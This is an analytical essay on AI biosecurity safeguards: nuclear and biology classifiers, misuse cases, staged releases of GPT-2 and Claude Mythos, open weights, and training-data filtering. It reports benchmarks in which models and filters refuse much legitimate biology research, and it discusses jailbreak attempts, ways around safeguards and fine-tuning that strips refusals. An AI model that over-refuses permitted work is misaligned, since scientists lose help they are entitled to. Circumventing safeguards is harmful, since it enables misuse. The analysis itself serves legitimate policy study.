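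The other large American developers have taken similar precautions. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026), which surveys company assessments, reports that OpenAI still classed GPT-5.5 as High in biology and chemistry. Google DeepMind placed Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro below its critical level for weapons but took precautions with both because Gemini 3 Pro had reached a lower level that triggers an alert. *CB Threat Models*, an unofficial copy of an Anthropic model card from April 2026, shows that the company also controls who can be exempted from its classifiers.

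A novice who asks for a weapon is fairly easy to recognise, but a sophisticated user asks the same questions as a working biologist. Anthropic's filter, now aimed at sophisticated users, will therefore also stop many working biologists.

### The nuclear classifier

Anthropic can't know which answers would reveal nuclear secrets, so it worked with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Department of Energy that looks after American nuclear weapons.

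Anthropic's *Nuclear safeguards for AI* describes the collaboration. NNSA staff spent a year testing Claude models in a secure setting. They then drew up a list of signs that a conversation might be about developing a weapon rather than about energy, medicine or policy, written so that it could be shared outside the government. Anthropic built a classifier from the list. The agency could not reveal secrets and the company did not want to hand over its users' conversations, so they tested the classifier on invented ones. Anthropic generated these from examples the agency supplied and ran them through the classifier, and the agency checked the labels.

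In preliminary tests the classifier caught 94.8 percent of the nuclear weapons queries and flagged none of the innocent ones. Overall, 96.2 percent of its labels were right. If the only errors were missed queries, a 5.2 percent miss rate and a 3.8 percent overall error rate imply that about 73 percent of the test consisted of weapons queries. FedScoop reports that there were more than 300 invented prompts. If the figures cover all of them, about 80 were innocent. A classifier that makes no mistakes on 80 innocent prompts could still have a true false-alarm rate of nearly 4 percent.

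That matters because most real conversations about nuclear subjects are innocent. Suppose one in a thousand is about building a weapon, and the classifier wrongly flags 1 percent of the rest. In 100,000 conversations it would flag about 95 correctly and about 1,000 wrongly, so more than nine flags in ten would be mistakes. These numbers are invented, but the classifier did raise false alarms once Anthropic began using it on part of its traffic in 2025. Events in the Middle East led many people to ask about nuclear weapons, and the classifier flagged some of their conversations. A second program, which summarises several flagged conversations together, correctly identified these as discussion of the news.

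The classifier also caught Anthropic's testers, who didn't know it was running. This result is better evidence than the invented prompts, though testers who write deliberately alarming questions are easier to catch than a careful engineer. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) notes that it can be hard to tell whether a user is a legitimate nuclear researcher or someone trying to learn to build a bomb.

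The method lets an agency check a company's filter without declassifying anything, and Anthropic has offered it to other developers. But outsiders have to trust the result, because nobody without a clearance can tell whether the list covers the most important questions, or whether it includes things that are neither secret nor dangerous.

### Five scientists and an unanswered question

Anthropic's September 2026 report was, to the company's knowledge, the first time a private company had published evidence of possible misuse of its platform for biological weapons. It describes five cases.

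| Research | Possible benefit | What the biology classifier did |
|---|---|---|
| Making chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus, spread more easily and evade immunity | Better vaccines and treatments | Blocked the original requests |
| Adapting bird flu to mammals | Early recognition of dangerous natural strains | Kept the work to Anthropic's weakest models |
| How relatives of the smallpox virus disable immune defences | Knowledge of how to weaken such viruses | Allowed it |
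| A catalogue of animal venoms and software to improve on them | Painkillers and antidepressants | Allowed nearly all of it |
| Redesigning toxins by computer | Mostly medical, as described by the researcher | Allowed nearly all of it |

In the bird flu case, the researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks, but Anthropic judged that these weak models had given mainly clerical help with planning and data. In the smallpox case, a much newer model drafted an entire grant application in about an hour, including the central hypothesis and the experimental design. In both toxin cases, the classifier was working as intended, since Anthropic had built it to keep novices from acquiring known mass-casualty weapons, not to stop trained people from studying new molecules.

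All five users were working scientists. Anthropic could not prove what they intended and does not claim that any of them meant harm. It established that they had used Claude from countries where it does not offer the service and had hidden their locations. In the two toxin cases, Anthropic gave this as its reason for the bans. It withheld the users' names, institutions and countries, and most of the biological details.

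Some of the reaction went further than the evidence. Volz's *New York Times* article *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* quotes the former Pentagon official Andrew Weber, who calls the cases "chilling examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using leading models. Jacob Klein, who runs the Anthropic team that investigated them, was more careful. It worried him that the chikungunya work was to take place at a military research institute, but such institutes also develop vaccines, and he told the newspaper that he did not know whether anyone meant to make a weapon.

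Anthropic also searched 30 days of activity linked to institutions of adversarial states and found roughly 35 separate research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, and some had notable dual-use potential. The number therefore reflects how much these institutions use Claude and is a poor measure of how many weapons projects exist. Anthropic says the cases are not evidence of an imminent threat. Outsiders can't check the company's account because it identifies nobody, though Weber and Susan Monarez, a former director of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, read it before publication.

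The cases show that even a more accurate classifier could not always tell harmful requests from harmless ones, because two people can send the same words, one to make a vaccine and the other to make a weapon. Research on how to weaken a virus also shows what makes it strong. Asking users about their purpose might not help, even if they answer sincerely. Anthropic says that most of the thousands of scientists in Biopreparat, part of the Soviet biological weapons programme, thought they were doing basic or defensive research.

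Anthropic concludes that companies need to know who their users are and which institutions stand behind their work, and to keep records of conversations long enough to notice patterns. This is probably right, but judging people by context requires a company to store what they write and sometimes read it, whereas a classifier can check a single message without keeping it. The researcher in the last case used Claude to help write progress reports for a national programme, and so showed a foreign company work that the programme apparently wanted to keep vague. Anthropic regards such disclosures as valuable intelligence, but scientists with nothing to hide may see them as a reason not to use Claude.

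Bans did not settle the matter either. The operator of the service behind the first case regained access within days.

### How much legitimate work the filters stop

Two groups published tests in July 2026 that measured both kinds of error, answering dangerous requests and refusing harmless ones. They got very different results, partly because they disagreed about which requests are harmless.

Marshall and colleagues, most of whom work at SecureBio, had 15 specialists write 542 prompts. A model ought to refuse 398 of these when an ordinary user asks, and answer the other 144. The team ran every prompt ten times on each of 52 models. Individual models refused between 5.6 and 96.4 percent of the 398 risky prompts, and only ten of those prompts drew consistent refusals from all 52 models.

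Most of the models answered more than 98 percent of the harmless prompts, and the exceptions were mainly Anthropic's. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused more of the risky prompts than any other model, but it answered only 76.3 percent of the harmless ones, wrongly refusing about 34 of the 144. Most of these mistakes were on subjects close to the dangerous ones, such as general questions about virology or laboratory safety. Marshall and colleagues also found that Anthropic's models were more likely than other companies' to refuse conceptual questions as well as practical ones.

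Refusal rates change over time. When the team retested Gemini 3.1 Pro some weeks later, it refused 73.5 percent of the risky prompts, up from 45.5 percent, and answered almost as many of the harmless ones as before, so Google had evidently improved its filter. Over the same period, GPT-5.5 and xAI's Grok 4.20 became more permissive, by 15 and 12 percentage points respectively. A scientist who relies on one of these models may find that it refuses a question it used to answer.

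The second test, *BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026), gave models longer jobs of the kind a biologist might hand to an assistant. Specialists adapted 61 legitimate tasks from published research and invented 46 others that concealed a danger in an attached file. The 16 tested combinations of a model and the software that runs it refused between 7 and 74 percent of the legitimate tasks and between 1 and 62 percent of the dangerous ones. Nearly all of them refused legitimate tasks more often than dangerous ones.

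Most of the refusals came from the companies' filters, before the model had begun to reason. GPT-5.5's filter stopped 40 percent of the legitimate tasks, while the model itself declined only 4 percent. Wintermute and colleagues think the filters react to alarming words. A request to find molecules that neutralise a snake toxin contains one, but a request to produce a protein described only in a data file may not.

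The comparison is a harsher test than everyday use. The specialists chose legitimate tasks full of alarming language and wrote the dangerous ones without it, so a filter based on wording was bound to do badly. Most of the lead researchers also work at two companies, American Wetware and LatchBio, which have an interest in AI tools for biology. Still, real virologists routinely write about pathogens and immune evasion, and a single refusal can ruin a many-step task.

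The two teams also disagree about which requests a model should refuse. Marshall and colleagues count 149 of their prompts as suitable for verified scientists but not for the public, so a model that refuses them passes the test. Wintermute and colleagues took their legitimate tasks, which may include similar work, from published papers, and they count a refusal as a hindrance to research. They point out that a model that refuses such a task is stricter than the journal that printed the method. A virologist could now read the 2012 bird flu papers in the library and find that a model will not discuss them in detail.

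Neither test measures how much the refusals improve safety. Marshall and colleagues recorded whether a model gave a substantive answer but not whether the answer was correct, and a wrong answer might set an attacker back. They also warn that one company's strictness achieves little if an equally capable model will answer, a problem that is worst for models anyone can download.

### Who decides what people may ask

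In 1979 the US government had to persuade a judge before it could stop *The Progressive* from printing an article. The biosecurity board that reviewed the bird flu papers published its reasons and how its vote split. An AI company needs nobody's permission to block an answer, because the constitutional presumption against prior restraint limits governments, not private companies. OpenAI also keeps some details of its safeguards secret to prevent attackers from exploiting them, so a scientist may not be able to find out exactly which rule blocked a question.

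As more research passes through a few companies' models, the companies' rules on refusals begin to work like a publication policy for the whole field. These rules differ between companies, and Wintermute and colleagues conclude that there is no consensus on how much research value is worth giving up for safety.

The companies reply that somebody has to act before a disaster, and that they are the ones who can. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it was unacceptable to "wait and see whether a bio threat event occurs" before choosing its safeguards. The companies also argue that they withhold detailed assistance but leave the underlying science publicly available, that they consult government agencies, and that legitimate scientists can apply for fuller access. OpenAI's *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age* says that the best way to improve biological security is to give "responsible defenders" advanced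 capabilities. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense*, a programme announced in May 2026 pays for trusted developers to use the company's biology model, GPT-Rosalind, for work such as early detection of outbreaks.

This was a good reply to critics of the narrow filters of 2025, which blocked almost no biology. It is weaker for filters that cover a wide range of ordinary research, because many more people now need an exemption and the company decides who gets one.

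Some outsiders would prefer the government to set the rules. Bettelheim and Owens (2026), in *How AI makes biological research more dangerous*, report growing calls for official review of new models in place of voluntary consultation. Tom Inglesby of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security told them that the public needs to know somebody is reviewing the most powerful models for national security risks. Officials would be more accountable than companies, but if they dictated which answers a model may give instead of only testing models, they would face the First Amendment questions that the *Progressive* case left open.

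Weber wants companies to limit the most capable biology tools to trusted researchers, and Anthropic recommends much the same for advanced biology in its September report. Marshall and colleagues support a version of this, but they warn that approved users may share their passwords and that checking someone's identity does not reveal their intentions. A scientist at a small laboratory, or in a country the company does not serve, may fail the check while doing harmless work, while someone with a good post at a respected institute would probably pass it whatever they planned to do with the answers.

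## Downloadable models and models held back

Classifiers, bans and identity checks work only while a model runs on computers that its developer controls. Once the developer publishes the trained parameters, or *weights*, anyone can run the model without those protections. A developer that fears misuse can keep the weights private, restrict who may use the model, or try to keep dangerous knowledge out of it from the start. OpenAI held back its language model GPT-2 in 2019, and critics accused it of exaggerating the danger. Anthropic restricted a model in 2026 on much better evidence. Neither company could expect to stay ahead for long, so the value of the delay depended on how people used it.

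### GPT-2 and the charge of exaggeration

On 14 February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2 but did not release the full model, the training data or the training code. The model, trained on text from 8 million web pages, wrote coherent paragraphs by repeatedly predicting the next word. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) lists the misuses the company feared, including misleading news stories, impersonation, automated abuse on social media, and spam. OpenAI published a technical paper and a much smaller version of the model. It called its decision to withhold the rest an experiment and said it was not sure the decision was right. It knew other researchers could reproduce the model, but hoped that few would do so at first and that the field would have time to discuss the problem.

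The company first released a version with 124 million parameters, followed by versions with 355 million in May and 774 million in August. It released the full model, with 1.5 billion, in November, nine months after the announcement.

Meanwhile OpenAI and several universities looked for signs of harm. In *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) report watching online forums with a history of spreading disinformation. They found people talking about misusing GPT-2, but nobody doing it. These people knew little about the technology, and their interest had faded by mid-May. Solaiman and colleagues think press coverage of the announcement prompted the talk, so OpenAI's warning had created a small attention hazard. They add that they could not have seen what a government was doing.

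Tests showed that GPT-2 could be misused. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute trained versions of it to write propaganda for four extremist ideologies. Cornell University researchers asked people to rate the credibility of the model's text. OpenAI reported in November that the 355-million-parameter version scored 6.07 out of ten, the 774-million version 6.72 and the full model 6.91. Most of the improvement had therefore come with the 774-million version, which was already public, so holding back the full model protected little.

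By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. Connor Leahy, at the Technical University of Munich, planned to publish his copy but changed his mind after talking to other researchers. Two master's students at Brown University published theirs before OpenAI released the full model. Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues report in *OpenGPT-2* that the students had no experience with language models. They adapted public code from a similar project, used about $50,000 worth of computing provided by Google, and built a substitute for the training data OpenAI had withheld. Four years later, people were still downloading the substitute dataset nearly 500,000 times a month, according to Brown University's *Four years later, AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students* (2023).

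Many specialists had doubted the danger from the start. Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2*, reported a largely negative reaction from academics, who said the model was nothing special and the secrecy was a way to get publicity. In August, MIT Technology Review found that some researchers still called the decision to withhold the model a stunt, while others thought it a sensible precaution. Howard thought the academics had missed the point because, although GPT-2 contained no great technical advance, showing that something can be done is often the most important step in developing a technology. In Bostrom's terms, the announcement was an idea hazard, which withholding the weights could not undo.

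EFF, an American digital rights group, made a better objection, that OpenAI had listed general risks without rigorously assessing any of them. OpenAI had also let a few journalists use the full model but not academics, so independent researchers could not check how dangerous it was. EFF rejected OpenAI's comparison with the coordinated disclosure of software flaws, because no company could release a patch that stops people believing fake news and OpenAI had set no date for releasing the model.

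The charge that OpenAI staged a publicity stunt is hard to prove. OpenAI's later conduct counts against it, since the company paid attention to the evidence and eventually released everything. But EFF was right that the evidence was thin. The lack of visible misuse doesn't show that the fear was foolish, because GPT-2 was a poor writer and needed close supervision by an operator.

### Claude Mythos Preview

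On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it did not plan to make the model generally available. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had found thousands of serious software flaws unknown to the developers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone undetected for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Another was in a line of code in widely used video software that automated tests had run five million times without detecting the flaw.

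Anthropic gave the model to eleven partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain critical software, so that they could find and repair flaws before attackers had a similar tool. For many unrepaired flaws, the company published only a *cryptographic hash*, a short code that hides the details but would later let the company prove what it had known.

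People who remembered GPT-2 were suspicious of the restriction on Claude Mythos. InfoQ (2026) describes an online discussion in which commenters asked whether it was more marketing. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had co-written OpenAI's 2019 announcement of GPT-2 with six others. But the software developer Simon Willison, who does not work for Anthropic, titled his post *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary* (Willison, 2026).

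The evidence of a threat also no longer depended on guesses about what somebody might do with the model. Maintainers can check a reported software flaw, and they had already repaired the examples Anthropic described. By early June, about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). Anthropic and its partners did the counting, and attackers may not be able to exploit every flaw with a high rating.

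| | GPT-2 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Main fear | Fake news, impersonation and spam | Attacks on widely used software |
| Evidence at the announcement | Samples of text and a list of risks | Thousands of unknown flaws, some already repaired |
| Who could use it first | A few journalists, then research partners | Organisations that maintain or defend software |
| What defenders could do | Warn readers and build imperfect detectors | Repair the flaws |
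| What the public got | The full model to download, after nine months | A similar model behind filters, after two months |

OpenAI held back GPT-2 for longer than Anthropic held back its model, although GPT-2 was less dangerous. But OpenAI then gave up all control of GPT-2 by publishing its weights, while Anthropic has never published its model's weights.

### One model in two versions

On 2 June Anthropic wrote that it did not have safeguards strong enough for a general release of such a model, and that to its knowledge no other developer did either. About a week later it released one to the public, Claude Fable 5, with classifiers that pass flagged requests about hacking, biology or chemistry to a weaker model. It also gave its security partners Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model without the limits on hacking.

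Such a fast change of position invites doubt, though Anthropic did publish some test results. Outsiders had spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, for which a reward was offered, and none had succeeded. The UK's AI Security Institute had made progress towards one in a short test. Anthropic thought it was probably impossible to prevent such jailbreaks completely, so it aimed to make them slow and expensive enough for its staff to notice.

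Anthropic kept this arrangement for later models. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), published on 9 November, it offered Fable 5.2 to everyone and let organisations doing security or biomedical work apply for Mythos 5.2. Both groups use the same underlying model, so the arrangement depends on how well the classifiers recognise a dangerous request, how carefully the company checks applicants, and whether it can keep anyone from stealing the weights.

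The abilities that justify restricting a model also spread to ordinary products. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports that Mythos 5.2 scored 76.3 percent on a test of hacking skill, up from 61.7 percent for Mythos 5.1. Claude Opus 5.5, which Anthropic recommends for most everyday work, scored 67.6 percent with its safeguards off. An everyday model had passed the previous generation's restricted model, so the company has to guard more of its products with each generation.

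Because Anthropic kept the weights, it could also withdraw the model at once. On 12 June the US government ordered the company to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. To make sure it complied, the company switched off both models for everyone. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that officials seemed to be worried about a way around Fable's safeguards. The company had seen a demonstration and thought it exposed only minor flaws that other public models could also find. Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that access to Fable 5 returned about two weeks later.

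### Why a download is different

Nobody could carry out such an order for an open-weight model. A government can make a website remove the file, but it cannot retrieve the copies people already have, and the developer may not know who has them. If someone finds a dangerous ability a month after release, the developer can warn people and fix the next version, but the old version will remain in use.

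Safeguards are also weaker on downloadable models. People who run the model on their own computers can leave out the classifiers. Training a model to refuse certain questions leaves most of the underlying knowledge in place, and further training can make the model answer again. Developers have tried to make refusals harder to remove, but when deciding whether to publish weights, they should still assume that capable users will get a version without them.

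A planned delay can also fail. In 2022 Stability AI first offered its image generator, Stable Diffusion, on its own servers and planned to publish the weights later. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) reports that the weights leaked after 12 days.

Many powerful AI tools for biology are already open. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* cites a count of 1,107 such tools in 76 countries. The analysts examined 57 leading ones closely, and 61.5 percent of those they classified as potentially dangerous were fully open source. They found no correlation between a tool's potential for misuse and how easy it was to get, which suggests that developers did not base release decisions on how dangerous a tool was.

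### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the training data

If people can remove a model's safeguards, its developer can try to limit the dangerous knowledge the model learns in the first place. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested this approach in *Deep Ignorance* (2025). They trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, and for some of them filtered text about biological threats out of the training data. They used a list of terms to flag suspicious documents, then a classifier to check them more closely. The filtering added less than 1 percent to the computing needed for training.

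The researchers then tried to put the knowledge back, as an attacker would, by training the filtered models on text about biological threats. The models still resisted after 10,000 steps of training on 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words), more than ten times as much as models with safeguards added after training could withstand. The researchers detected no loss of unrelated abilities from the filtering.

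Three hundred million tokens is roughly the length of two thousand books, so an amateur would find it hard to collect that much relevant text, though a state would find it much easier. The models were also far smaller than the leading ones of 2026, and the result may not hold for models that can learn more from less text. The finding about unrelated abilities doesn't apply to virologists' work, which is closely related to what the filter removed.

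The developers of Evo 2, a model that reads and writes DNA, made a similar attempt. They trained it on about nine trillion letters of DNA from all the main branches of life but left out viruses known to infect humans. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* reports that other researchers trained it further on data from 110 such viruses. It then had a modest ability to recognise variants of the COVID-19 virus that evade immunity.

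This looks much easier than restoring the knowledge in the *Deep Ignorance* models, but the two results are hard to compare. The models are of different kinds, and a modest score on one task falls far short of designing a virus. Evo 2 had also learned a lot about how genes work in general, which probably made it easier to teach the rest. The missing data were still available to others, so leaving them out of the model did not stop anyone from adding them later.

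Some scientists therefore want to control the data itself. *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (2026), a proposal by Doni Bloomfield, Jassi Pannu and colleagues, would keep nearly all biological data open and set rising levels of security for the rest. The strictest controls would cover data that could best teach a model what makes a virus more dangerous. Such controls could work for unpublished results, but they can do little about data that thousands of people have already copied. Someone would also have to decide which scientists may see the data, the same difficulty that made redacting the bird flu papers impractical in 2012.

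### What filtering cannot do

O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models could still use dangerous information if it appeared in the prompt, for example through a search tool. Since many models can now search the web, filtering protects best against knowledge that is hard to find or takes long study to understand, and much less against facts that a quick search would turn up.

Filtering also takes knowledge away from people with good uses for it. During the COVID-19 pandemic, scientists used AI models of proteins to predict how the virus might evade immunity and to speed up work on vaccines. A model trained without data on human viruses is less useful for both. A company that runs its own models can give approved scientists an unfiltered version, but everyone who downloads an open-weight model gets the same version.

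A capable enough model may also work out knowledge that its developers removed from its training data. Anthropic tested its Mythos-class models on harmless viruses that doctors use to deliver gene therapies, asking them to predict how a genetic change would affect the assembly of the virus's outer shell. The measurements were unpublished, so the models could not have memorised them. Anthropic had not trained the models for this task, yet they did better than advanced models built specifically for proteins. The test covered only one trait, which the company calls the simplest to predict. Still, the result suggests that general reasoning can partly replace missing knowledge, and models are getting better at reasoning.

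Filtering training data looks even less promising against hacking. Anthropic attributes Mythos Preview's ability to find software flaws to its general skill at programming and reasoning, so a developer could remove every text on computer security and still have a model that can find them. To remove that ability, the developer would have to weaken the model's programming and reasoning, which are much of what customers pay for.

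### How many months holding back can buy

A company that withholds a model protects people only until someone else releases an equally capable one. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka calculated from benchmark scores that the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models available to the public. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. For cybersecurity alone, the research group Epoch AI put the gap at six to seven months in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026).

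If Epoch AI's figure applied to Mythos Preview, a comparable model would have become available for download in October or November 2026. Anthropic expected a somewhat longer wait. It wrote in June that many other companies would have such models within 6 to 12 months, or between December 2026 and June 2027, and might release them without safeguards. GPT-2 had a similar lead. The students at Brown published their copy six to nine months after OpenAI's announcement.

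These estimates are rough. Raschka compared open models with publicly available closed ones, but companies often have stronger unreleased models, so the gap measured from when a company first builds a model is longer. An average score can also hide a weakness in the skill that matters, as the longer gap in cybersecurity suggests. Competitors can narrow the gap by training their own models on a leading model's answers, a practice Anthropic tries to detect and block. The gap could also widen suddenly if the few companies that publish the best weights stopped doing so. The evidence supports an estimate of three months to a year, and closer to half a year for hacking.

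### The case for using the delay

Whether half a year is enough depends on how fast defenders work. If they start with a fixed list of flaws and repair a tenth of those remaining each month, 53 percent will still be open after six months. If they repair a third each month, only 9 percent will be. These rates are invented, but they show why a delay does little good unless someone pays for repairs. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in free use of the model and gave $4 million to groups that support open-source software. By June it thought the bottleneck had moved from finding flaws to checking, reporting and patching them. The model can help with some of this work, and many partners were using it to write patches.

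OpenAI achieved less in its nine months. It built a detector that recognised about 95 percent of GPT-2's text, but admitted that this was not accurate enough to use alone. Its partners also learned more about how people react to such text, but OpenAI could not have produced the equivalent of a software patch, however long it waited.

People who favour restriction can also argue, as Judge Warren did in the *Progressive* case, that it is safer to risk the mistake that can be corrected, since a company can publish the weights later. This argument is strong if a model might help someone kill a great many people, but weaker if a rival will soon publish a similar model, because waiting then gives up the benefits without preventing the harm.

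### The case for open release

Howard made the best early argument for release, although he was unsure whether OpenAI should have released GPT-2. He estimated that reproducing it would cost about $100,000. A foreign government planning to interfere in an election could easily pay that, while most people trying to stop it could not. Withholding the model would therefore keep it from many defenders but few of the most serious attackers. Gokaslan and colleagues gave a similar reason for publishing their copy, since such models were then the best tools for recognising machine-written text.

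The argument still has force. By June 2026 about 200 organisations had or were about to get Mythos Preview, while Anthropic thought that hundreds of thousands of organisations and individuals would probably need similar abilities to defend themselves. A company that chooses 200 will favour large, well-known organisations, though Anthropic did include some groups that maintain open-source software. A small hospital abroad has to wait, and the June shutdown shows that one order from the US government can cut off even customers who have access. If those customers had downloaded the weights, they could have kept using them.

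EFF also worried that secrecy would concentrate AI research in a few companies and keep everyone else from checking their claims. Outsiders can examine an open-weight model as closely as they like, but they can test a closed model only in the ways the company allows. The *Deep Ignorance* researchers could test their filter thoroughly because they had complete control of their models.

The case for releasing a model openly is strongest when defenders can use it at least as well as attackers and society can recover from the worst outcome. GPT-2 met both conditions. A model that finds software flaws may meet the first once defenders have had time to fix the most serious flaws, so a short delay followed by wider access is a reasonable policy. Releasing a model that could help people produce a dangerous virus is harder to justify at any stage, because developing a vaccine or improving hospitals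 takes much longer than patching software.
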